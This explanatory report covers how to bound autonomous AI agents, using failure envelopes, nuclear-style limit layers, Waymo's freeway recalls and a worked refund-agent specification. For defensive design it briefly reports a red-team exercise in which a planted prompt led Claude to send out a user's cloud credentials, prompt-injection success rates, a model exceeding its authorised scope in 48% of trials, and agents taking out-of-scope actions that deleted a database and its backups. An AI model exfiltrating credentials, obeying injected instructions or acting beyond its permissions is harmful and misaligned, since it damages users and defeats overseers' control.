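# Operational limits and failure envelopes for autonomous AI agents, and the bodies that oversee them

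## How autonomous agents act, and where limits can be placed

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers, file expenses and issue payments. Because an agent acts on real systems, its mistakes can delete files or send money to the wrong person. Organisations therefore set operational limits, each a single, checkable constraint on what an agent may do, where, how fast or at what cost. Some also have an oversight body, a standing group of people with a formal mandate to review or decide how the organisation uses AI.

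Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Not every product that uses such a model is an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reserves the term for systems in which the model controls the work, choosing the next step and recognising when the job is finished. This definition excludes simple chatbots.

### The agent loop

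A model on its own cannot touch a bank account or a file. Ordinary software around it, the harness, turns its text into actions. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the management of what the model gets to read as parts of the harness. The fullest public account of such a loop comes from an OpenAI engineer, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, who describes the company's coding agent, Codex. It runs like this:

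1. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the computer the agent is working on, and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a command.
3. The harness carries out the tool call or refuses it.
4. The harness adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
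5. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. When the accumulated text nears the model's context limit, the Codex harness replaces it with a shorter version, so the user's early remarks may later reach the model only in condensed form.

Step 3 matters most for anyone who wants to limit an agent. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) built a harness around this division, in which the model proposes an action and the application that hosts the agent authorises it. Their list of threats includes an agent that changes files outside its task and a command that irreversibly deletes or publishes something. In both cases a check can be placed between the proposal and the action, but it has to be in the right place. Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network,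 but Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own guardrails.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives an everyday example in which a user asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads the photos, sorts the expenses and submits them, and the company's system flags one hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The model has no information about the cap, so it may pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. A sensible set of limits would treat fetching the policy differently from submitting a claim, because submitting a claim alters a company record and fetching the policy changes nothing.

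### Credentials, permissions and reversibility

A tool call succeeds only if the receiving system accepts it, so the agent needs credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) that show on whose behalf it is calling. The permissions attached to those credentials determine what the agent may do, for instance read customer orders but not change them. An agent that uses an employee's credentials can do whatever that employee can do, whether or not the task requires it.

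Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-to-paste prompt that looked like a routine request from a colleague. One of the setup steps told Claude, Anthropic's model, to read the file holding the user's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt, and over 25 repetitions Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, a filter had nothing unusual to catch. Anthropic concluded that only a barrier outside the model would have worked, either a network rule that blocks the upload or a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach. Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent, keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine that runs the agent's code and gives the machine a token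 with narrower permissions for each session.

Permissions determine whether an agent can take an action, while reversibility concerns what can be done about it afterwards. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on agents in regulated settings, treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on what the tool does and what a rollback would take in practice. A manager's approval doesn't make an email any easier to recall, but a recent backup does make a deleted file easier to restore. OpenAI's guide suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. It also suggests sending irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, to a person until people have more confidence in the agent.

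### Five places for a limit

Control over an agent is usually split between two organisations. The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer puts it to use. If a shop connects Claude to its order system, Anthropic is the developer and the shop is the deployer. One organisation can also fill both roles, as when OpenAI's researchers work with OpenAI's own agents. When the roles are separate, the developer does not know the shop's refund policy and the shop cannot retrain the model. Anthropic therefore urges its customers to think carefully about which tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent.

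Suppose the shop wants a rule that the agent may not refund more than $100 without an employee's approval. It can put that rule, or something close to it, in five places.

1. The model's training. The developer controls this, and can train a model to pause before consequential steps, though it will hardly train in one shop's figure of $100.
2. The instructions. The deployer normally writes the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads ahead of the user's request, and can state the rule there in plain words.
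3. The harness. Whoever builds the agent, be it a software company or the deployer's own engineers, controls this code, which can compare the amount in each tool call with 100 and refuse the call.
4. The permissions of the systems that the agent reaches. The administrators of those systems, often the deployer's IT staff, can put a payment ceiling on the agent's account.
5. A human approval. The deployer normally decides which actions must wait for a person and who that person is, although in consumer products the user often decides both.

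Vendors categorize the parts of an agent differently. Anthropic lists the model, harness, tools and environment, and counts instructions as part of the harness. Instructions are worth a separate category because a written rule works only if the model follows it (a soft limit), while a check in the code or the payment system works regardless of what the model produces (a hard limit).

Training can change a model's behaviour substantially. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports results from a test the company built to see whether models go beyond their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on one test, but it does not guarantee the same behaviour on other tasks. Failure rates that look negligible also rise when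 attackers can try repeatedly and adapt. On a benchmark of attempts to slip malicious instructions to an agent, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5 to 6% of cases when they had 100 adaptive attempts.

Instructions have the same weakness, though it looks milder. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for people who build on that model, mentions that an instruction to answer directly without deliberating did not stop the model from deliberating at medium effort settings and above. This is harmless, but a builder would have been wrong to rely on the instruction to turn deliberation off. An instruction about refunds likewise doesn't guarantee that the model will comply.

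The evidence for human approval is mixed, although it looks like the safest place to put a limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network, and users approved about 93% of the requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. But Anthropic also found that people pay less attention to each request the more of them they see. Placing a limit elsewhere, with a sandbox inside which the agent could work largely without asking, cut the number of requests by 84%.

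### Levels of autonomy

The importance of human approval depends on how the deployer uses the agent. Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and to the levels of driving automation. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels.

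Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the role left to the user. To show that the level is a choice, they keep the model, the tools and the request the same at every level, using a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | The user's role | How the work goes | What the user can still do |
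|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and searches; the agent suggests queries and summarises on demand | Direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent agree on a plan and divide the tasks | Take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Comment, pause the agent, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approve, reject, supply credentials |
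| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Read the logs, switch the agent off |

Autonomy in this sense is separate from what the essay calls agency, which is roughly the agent's capacity to act and grows with its tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps consulting its user has low autonomy and high agency. Assessing the risk therefore requires knowing what an agent can access as well as its level of autonomy.

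The shop's refunds show why the same model needs different limits at different levels. At level 2 the agent drafts each refund and an employee issues it, so a bad draft wastes a minute of the employee's time. At level 4 the employee sees only refunds above $100. If the agent issues 400 smaller ones in a day, up to $40,000 can leave the company without review, so the shop now needs a ceiling on the daily total, which it didn't need at level 2. At level 5 nobody is available to approve refunds, so the agent has to refuse any above $100, and the daily ceiling has to stop the agent automatically.

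The boundary between levels 4 and 5 is less distinct than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues note that if a level 4 agent needs only one simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone, the two carry similar risks. They leave open how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping requests, and the 93% figure suggests that this concern is more than theoretical.

Measuring an agent's level of autonomy is also awkward. The essay proposes running the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding help each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. But one agent can fail the unaided round because its designers made it wait for approval, and another because it is bad at the task. Unless someone studies the logs of what help they asked for, both agents get the same level, which fits poorly with the claim that autonomy is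 a design choice separate from capability.

### How long agents now work alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026 on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over a six-month period needed at least one human intervention.

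Agents can do much more under favourable conditions. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without researchers steering it. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, and a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every shell command and file edit before it ran. The task was unusually well suited to this approach because the agents started from 47 results that an earlier project had proved, and software could verify every step of the proof. Software cannot verify other kinds of decision, such as whether a customer deserved a refund.

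In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A deployer therefore has to choose an agent's level of autonomy before anyone can say precisely what the agent can do. This leaves every organisation that lets an agent act on its systems with the questions of what the limits are and who answers for them.

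## Operating envelopes and failure envelopes defined

An agent's operating envelope is the set of conditions and actions within which an organisation permits it to work. Its failure envelope covers the conditions in which it is likely to fail, how often it fails in them, and the most harm each kind of failure can do. The organisation chooses the operating envelope, so the shop from the previous section can change its rule of "No refund above $100 without approval" in an afternoon. The failure envelope depends on the agent and the systems around it, and people can only estimate it. If the shop's agent pays the wrong person in one of every 500 cases where two customers share a name, that is part of its failure envelope even if nobody at the shop has noticed.

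### A term from the mechanics of materials

The term "failure envelope" comes from the mechanics of materials. Whether a block of rock breaks depends on how several stresses combine. For example, rock under heavy pressure from all sides withstands more shear (force that slides one part of the block past another) than rock under light pressure. Engineers therefore plot the combinations of stress at which the rock breaks and draw a line through them. That line is the failure envelope, and the block holds as long as the stresses on it stay inside.

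The term has no settled definition for AI agents, though several authors have come close. *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (2024), a paper on vision and language models, uses "failure landscape". It counts a model as failing under given conditions when its output scores worse than the output a person specified, by more than a chosen tolerance. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an "agent operational envelope" with five parts: the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the properties that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and the level of autonomy. Their example is a compliance agent that may flag suspicious transactions and file reports but may not approve loans. This envelope specifies permissions and includes neither a failure rate nor a loss.

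Applied to an agent, the engineers' term "envelope" could mean either of two things. One is the set of conditions under which the agent fails. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports an experiment in which the rate of agents losing control rose from 0% to 55% when the constraints on the agent had degraded and it also had an unsafe action available that it could carry out. As with the rock, the combination mattered more than any single condition. Pressure to reach the goal only amplified the effect.

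The other possible meaning is how much harm a failure can do, which software engineers often call the blast radius. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines this as everything that one mistake can reach before a new authorisation decision is required. It depends on the agent's credentials, file permissions and network routes, and on which other services will act for it, but not on the model's skill. A coding agent that fails a third of its tasks in a disposable sandbox does no harm, while a payments agent with full access to a company's accounts may ruin the company even if it fails only once in 100,000 tasks.

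### The definition used here

A usable definition must include both meanings. Suppose the shop sorts the situations its agent may face into classes. A class *c* specifies the task, the kind of input, and the agent's tools and permissions. For each class, *p*(*c*) is the probability that the agent fails at a task, and *L*(*c*) is the largest loss that one failure could cause before something stops it. The failure envelope is the record of both values for every class.

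The shop then chooses the highest failure probability it will accept, *P*, and the largest loss it will accept, *K*, and takes a margin off each. The operating envelope is the set of classes that pass both tests:

*p*(*c*) ≤ *P* − *m*₁ and *L*(*c*) ≤ *K* − *m*₂

As an invented example, if *P* is 2% with a margin of one percentage point and *K* is $5,000 with a margin of $1,000, the failure rate shown for a class must be at most 1% and the largest loss at most $4,000.

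| Class of conditions | *p*(*c*) | *L*(*c*) | Inside the operating envelope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund under $100, order on file | 0.3% | $100 | Yes |
| The same, but the customer has pasted in text from elsewhere | 4% | $100 | No, it fails too often |
| Refunds to every buyer of a faulty product | 0.5% | $40,000 | No, the loss is too large |
| The same, with a daily stop at $4,000 | 0.5% | $4,000 | Yes |

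The last two rows differ only in a hard limit. The agent is no better at its job in the fourth row than in the third, but the class is now inside the envelope because the limit means a failure does less harm.

Risk assessors often combine probability and severity into one value. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, ranks hazards by an index based on their product. But a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 both come to $10, even though only the $10 million loss could put the shop out of business. Separate limits on probability and severity distinguish these two risks.

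However, a fixed ceiling on loss that excluded deaths would exclude all driving, because a car can kill someone on almost any road. For activities like driving, the acceptable probability of a loss has to shrink as the possible loss grows. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) applies this principle in its rule for delegating work to agents, which requires more confidence that an action is authorised when the action is more severe.

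The margin is there because the values are estimates. Suppose the agent handles 300 test refunds without a mistake. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would do the same about 5% of the time, so the result supports, at most, the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. This also assumes that the test requests resemble those from the shop's real customers.

### Aircraft and driverless cars

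An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of combinations of speed, altitude and load factor (the lift on the wings as a multiple of the aircraft's weight) in which it can fly safely. The wings stall if the pilot flies too slowly, and the structure can fail if the pilot flies too fast or pulls up too hard. US rules set an explicit structural margin by requiring the structure of a large passenger aircraft to bear 1.5 times the greatest load that engineers expect in service.

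A flight envelope works because a few physical quantities describe its boundary, instruments measure them throughout the flight, and engineers know how each one leads to failure. The shop's agent has no comparable instruments. Software can read the amount of a refund, but it can't measure how misleading a customer's message is.

Driverless cars are closer to the agent's situation, since what matters on a road is hard to reduce to a few numbers. Their engineers use an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions a driving system is meant for. Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* quotes the standard definition from SAE J3016, the car industry's vocabulary for driving automation. The definition covers the operating conditions that engineers specifically designed the system for, including restrictions of place, weather and time of day, and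 the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

A domain is a written description, so other fields can use the concept too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) identifies 52 candidate use cases for financial agents and treats each as a domain. An agent assessed for market research should refuse to act on margin calls. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers could require a bounded mission envelope before anyone fields an agent.

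A domain can also exclude things a machine can do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can navigate a crowded hospital corridor, though hospital policy forbids this at certain hours. Once the robot leaves the certified domain, the later safety guarantees no longer apply.

The SAE definition describes what engineers designed a system for, but it doesn't set a failure rate inside the domain or a limit on the damage. The financial scheme partly addresses this by including the cost of failure in each domain's description.

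### The layers of the nuclear scheme

The US rule 10 CFR 50.36 (*Technical specifications*) requires nuclear reactor operators to work within written limits, which they derive from the plant's safety analysis. It attaches a required response to each kind of breach. In an example from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the plant's limit is also 1,325.

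The rule separates three kinds of limit.

- A safety limit protects the physical barriers that keep radioactivity in. If the plant exceeds one, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the regulator agrees.
- A limiting safety system setting is the point at which automatic protection acts. The operator must set it so that the protection corrects the problem before the plant reaches the safety limit.
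- A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of working equipment with which the plant may run. If the plant falls below it, the operator shuts down or takes a permitted remedial action until the equipment is back.

The rule also requires surveillance, meaning regular tests and inspections to confirm that the equipment works and operation stays within the limits. Each of the four requirements has a counterpart for the shop's agent.

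| Layer | What it could be for the refund agent | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | The agent pays out no more than $5,000 in a day | The shop shuts the agent down, finds the cause, and restarts it only when someone outside the product team agrees |
| Limiting safety system setting | The payment system freezes the agent's account at $4,000 | The freeze is automatic, and an employee reviews the day's refunds |
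| Limiting condition for operation | The order database, the log and the freeze itself all work | The agent drafts refunds for employees to issue until the fault is repaired |
| Surveillance requirement | A weekly test triggers the freeze on a dummy account | The shop treats a failed test as a broken freeze |

The margin is the gap between $4,000 and $5,000, and the shop can calculate how large it has to be. Suppose a faulty agent can issue 20 refunds of $100 a minute and the freeze takes 30 seconds to work. The agent can issue another ten refunds, worth $1,000, in that time, so the freeze has to trigger at $4,000 or lower. If the shop relied instead on an employee who needs ten minutes to react, the agent could issue $20,000 in refunds before being stopped, and no trigger would be low enough.

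The limit in the table applies to all payments, including correct ones, because software can add up payments as they happen, but the shop learns only later which ones were wrong. Reactor operators likewise limit pressure, which they can measure, to protect barriers whose condition is harder to observe.

Capping the possible loss directly is simpler still. Another part of the US code, Part 53, requires limits on the amount of radioactive material in certain reactor systems (eCFR). The shop could similarly give the agent a separate account that never holds more than $5,000. If the bank allows no overdraft, the agent cannot spend more than that even if every other control fails.

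Coolant under pressure follows known physics, so a nuclear safety analysis can predict what will happen at pressures the plant has never reached. The shop cannot do this for its agent, because *p*(*c*) comes from tests, and tests of one class reveal little about an untested class.

### Waymo's freeway closures

The operating envelope of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is public. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the domain that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved. The domain covers freeways, highways, city streets and rural roads, at all speed limits and all hours, in all weather except when snow or ice is widespread on the road. The statement does not mention construction zones or lane closures.

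According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that the driving system had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company stopped freeway driving, changed the software and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Public freeway rides returned from 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

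By autumn, the cars were entering closures again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, while KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* puts it in the following week. KQED also reports that another car appeared to try to get around a police traffic break.

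On 11 November the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, and Waymo then halted freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a permanent remedy (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). *L*(*c*) is the worst that could happen, so the absence of injuries does not make it small, and the DMV pointed out that the zones contained construction workers.

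Waymo and the DMV seem to have described the domain badly. They had put all freeway driving into one class, although the spring incidents pointed to a much higher failure rate near closures than elsewhere. One can argue instead that the cars had left their domain, because Waymo's statement covers roads and areas "accessible for ride-hailing" and a lane full of construction equipment is hardly accessible to a taxi. But a car comes upon a closure while driving on an open freeway, well inside the domain, and recognising the closure is part of driving there.

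The description also stayed the same after those incidents. Apart from the service area, the wording in the August 2026 statement dates from an application that the DMV approved in March 2025. On 14 August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's letter *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* approved an updated passenger safety plan to go with a larger service area.

Better wording alone would not have kept the cars out. Waymo designed them to reach a safe state when they meet conditions outside their operating parameters, but a car that fails to recognise a construction zone will not respond that way. An exclusion works only if someone or something can detect the excluded condition. The cars did not detect closures reliably, so the DMV excluded the whole freeway network, which is easy to identify from a map. This also ruled out the freeway trips that would have gone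 well. Waymo responded similarly to a flood-related recall earlier in 2026, when, according to NHTSA, it tightened the weather constraints on its cars and updated their maps while it worked on a full remedy.

### Conditions that nobody can list

A careful engineer could at least have put construction zones on a list. General-purpose agents raise a harder problem, because they take requests in ordinary language and read whatever web pages, files and messages the work brings up. The objection to operating envelopes runs as follows:

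1. An operating envelope is a set of classes of conditions, so somebody has to describe the classes in advance.
2. Nobody can list the conditions that a general-purpose agent will meet.
3. For a condition that nobody has listed, nobody has estimated the failure probability or the largest loss.
4. The envelope must therefore either exclude all unlisted conditions, in which case the agent is no longer general-purpose, or admit conditions that nobody has assessed, in which case the envelope guarantees very little.

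Step 2 is hard to deny. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that even for driving, testers cannot enumerate every situation and have to aim for all the essential ones. Enumeration is no easier for office work. Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, banking, insurance and healthcare and checked them against 125 regulatory requirements, which should be easier to cover than other situations because they are already written down. Their method, which derives scenarios from a formal description of the industry, reached 48.3% coverage, against 33.1% for a method based on invented customer personas.

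Ryan and McDermid, who work on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, take the objection further, arguing that a list can mislead even about the conditions on it. People describe a domain in terms of roads, weather and pedestrians, while a machine-learning component works on arrays of numbers and may categorise situations quite differently. They give the example of a picture of street art on a building, which an image-recognition model labelled as a bus. A person defining a domain would not have thought to exclude murals. They also warn against assuming that conditions that are difficult for people, such as fog and rain, will be the difficult ones for a model.

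*p*(*c*) may be an average over cases that look alike only to people. Suppose an agent handles 99% of the cases in a class perfectly and always fails on the remaining 1%, for a reason nobody has spotted. Its measured failure rate is 1%, and the shop admits the class. If those failing cases later grow to 10% of the class, the failure rate becomes 10%, although neither the agent nor the written description has changed. Tuan and Sanyal encountered a similar problem at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent that screened new customers handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches on a UN sanctions list because a misconfigured rule had dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names.

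Ryan and McDermid propose examining the model itself to work out the domain in which it actually performs, then monitoring for departures from that domain. They say they do not know how feasible this is. Retraining can also shift the actual domain, so part of the safety work would have to be redone after an update.

Khlaaf accepts step 2 but rejects the demand behind it. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general. By the same logic, an assessor should not try to evaluate a general model for every conceivable task. Khlaaf proposes writing an operational design domain for each intended use, covering the application, the people involved, the ways harm can arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age or disability) and the assets at stake. The assessor then looks for hazards in each category and in how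 the categories interact.

This is an improvement for an organisation that knows what it will use an agent for. The shop can assess the agent's use for refunds without considering poetry or tax law. The method helps less when an employer gives all its staff an assistant for general use, because nobody can assess an intended use that open-ended. It also identifies hazards without measuring their probability. Khlaaf treats this as an open problem, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

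### Bounding actions and losses instead

Another answer to the objection is to limit what the agent can do in any situation, instead of listing situations. The refund agent has only a short list of tools, however varied the messages customers write. If the payment system refuses any refund over $100 and any total over $5,000 a day, those ceilings hold for every message, including the ones nobody foresaw. Even if the shop assumes a failure probability of 1, it knows that it can lose at most $5,000 a day through refunds. Step 3 of the objection therefore fails for the size of the loss, but still holds for the probability of failure.

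*Toward a Science of Intent* describes a scheme in which an agent acts alone inside a defined set of authorised actions, asks at the boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) extends the idea to agents that delegate work to other agents. Each agent has a damage budget, and each resource has a score between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse could do. Before every action, software deducts the resource's score from the agent's budget. A sub-agent can never receive wider permissions or a larger budget than the agent that delegated to it, so however long the chain of delegation, an attacker who takes over a sub-agent can reach nothing that the original agent couldn't.

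Some evidence from real incidents supports this approach. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 incident reports and found that in 20 of them the environment allowed the agent's out-of-scope action to take effect. A tighter environment might have stopped many of these actions. But the proportion is weak evidence of how often tight limits work, because incidents in which the environment blocked the agent are less likely to be reported.

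Estimating the largest possible loss first requires knowing what the agent can reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an incident in which an organisation lost both a database and its backups because the agent held a credential that both systems accepted. Anyone counting on the backups would have expected to lose some hours of work at most, and would have badly underestimated the loss. An envelope that omits a path to a system is as unreliable as one that omits a situation.

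*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nested containment, from a sandbox around the process out to a cap on spending, but acknowledges that individually safe actions can be dangerous in combination. An agent may have good reason to read customer records and to send emails, but with both permissions it can leak the records. A damage budget does not prevent this if it only adds up the scores of individual actions. If reading the records and sending an email each score 0.1, the agent stays within a budget of 0.3 even when it leaks the records, which is far more harmful than either score suggests.

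Tighter limits can be inconvenient, and they can also lead an agent to make worse decisions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* includes one organisation's report on a year of using agents internally, which found that agents with overly narrow permissions made decisions using incomplete information. Cutting permissions to reduce *L*(*c*) can therefore raise *p*(*c*). For example, if the shop prevents its agent from reading order histories to protect customers' privacy, the agent might start to refund orders that were never paid for.

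The reply is weakest where software cannot measure the harm. A payment system can compare an amount with $100, but "send a message to the customer" is the same tool call whether the message confirms a delivery date or discloses someone else's address. To tell the two apart, a check has to interpret the content and the situation, so it can again meet conditions that nobody listed. *Toward a Science of Intent* allows for this by treating many real envelopes as probabilistic, since their tests rely on natural language or a model's judgement. Waymo's case is harder still, because a car enters a construction zone by steering and accelerating, which are actions it needs on every trip. No list of forbidden actions would have kept the cars off Route 101.

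## Writing limits that software can check

A refund agent is easier to limit than a driverless car, because all its payments pass through software that can read the amounts. But that software can't enforce an instruction such as "keep refunds small". A checkable rule must specify the action that triggers it, the facts to look up, the comparison to make and the consequence. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a paper on in-car assistants, gives the example of a policy that turning on the air conditioning must also close every window that is more than 20% open. The trigger is the call that turns on the air conditioning. The software then fetches the window positions, compares each with 20%, and requires a further call to close each window above that.

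This policy was easy to convert because it contained a number and the car could measure the quantity. An organisation that writes limits for an agent often has to choose the number and provide a way to measure the quantity.

### The refund agent's specification

An online shop might let an agent issue refunds by itself, with limits of 200 euros per refund, 60 refunds an hour and 5,000 euros a day. A full specification needs more than these three figures.

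| Kind of limit | Rule for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Tools and arguments | The agent may look up a customer, read an order, issue a refund and send a message. Each refund is at most 200 euros, and refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid for it |
| Data and systems in reach | The agent reads only the orders of the customer it has identified, sees no card numbers, and writes only to the email address on the order |
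| Money | At most 5,000 euros in refunds in any 24 hours |
| Time and computation | At most 10 minutes and 40 tool calls for each customer request |
| Rate | At most 60 refunds in any 60 minutes, at least one minute apart |
| Order of actions | The agent identifies the customer and reads the order before it issues a refund |
| Approval | An employee issues any refund above 200 euros, and approves any refund for which the warehouse has no returned parcel on record |
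| Stopping | The agent stops when it reaches the 24-hour budget, when the software refuses ten calls in a row, when the order database or the log fails, or when an employee halts it |
| Safe state | The payment system freezes the agent's account until an employee restarts it. Employees take over open cases, and nobody repeats a payment with an unknown result before checking whether it went through |

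The first row limits both the tools the agent may use and the arguments, which are the values it passes to a tool, such as the order number and the amount. If the row limited only the tools, an agent allowed to issue refunds could issue one for 9,000 euros.

Each rule also needs an outcome. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), a design for software built around agents, distinguishes four: the software can allow an action, block it, sanitise it (let it through in altered form) or escalate it to a person. Sanitising works for messages, since software can remove a card number and send the rest, but it works badly for payments. If the software cut a 250-euro refund to 200, the customer would be 50 euros short without anyone having decided that.

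An approval has to cover a specific action. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that checks an agent's tool calls against a company's policy. In this design, each confirmation from the user covers one attempt to change a record, so the agent has to ask again if the attempt fails. At the shop, an employee's approval would cover one attempt, for one amount on one order.

The wording of a rule also determines what happens when a fact is missing. Suppose the shop doesn't want the agent to refund customers whose accounts it has suspended. "Block the refund if the account is suspended" lets the payment through when the customer database returns no status, while "allow the refund only if the account is active" stops it. Yu and colleagues prefer the second form for confirmations and authorisations for this reason. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement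 for Agentic Systems*, write a rule of this kind in Datalog, a language for querying databases:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

It denies any call to a protected system that has no approval on record. If the approval system is down, the agent can't make the call.

### The worst loss before a stop

With these limits the shop can calculate how much money a faulty agent could pay out before it stops. Let *B* be the budget, *r* the highest rate of refunds, *v* the highest value of one refund, and *t* the time the shop takes to detect the fault and stop the agent. Then

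worst loss = min(*B*, *r* × *v* × *t*)

The agent can pay out at most 60 × 200 = 12,000 euros an hour, or 200 euros a minute. If the shop takes 36 minutes to detect a problem and stop the agent, the agent could pay out 7,200 euros in that time, but its budget limits the worst loss to 5,000 euros. If the shop needs only 15 minutes, it stops the agent before the budget runs out, and the worst loss is 3,000 euros.

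The two figures are equal at 25 minutes, so in the worst case, cutting the response time from 36 minutes to 30 would save the shop nothing, while cutting it from 25 to 20 would save 1,000 euros. A shop that can't respond within 25 minutes is better off lowering the budget.

The formula holds only if the specification defines its terms strictly, and small changes in wording can break it.

- **Spacing.** If the rate limit were only a count of 60 an hour, a faulty agent could issue 25 refunds of 200 euros in the first minute and use up the whole budget. Stopping it after 15 minutes would then save nothing. The rule that refunds must be at least a minute apart prevents this.
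- **The day.** If the budget reset at midnight, a fault that began at 23:42 and lasted 36 minutes could cost 3,600 euros before midnight and 3,600 after it. The total of 7,200 euros exceeds the daily budget, though neither day's total does. A budget for any 24 hours closes this gap.
- **The restart.** If the agent resumed by itself whenever the budget allowed, it could lose another 5,000 euros every day until somebody noticed. The freeze has to last until a person lifts it.
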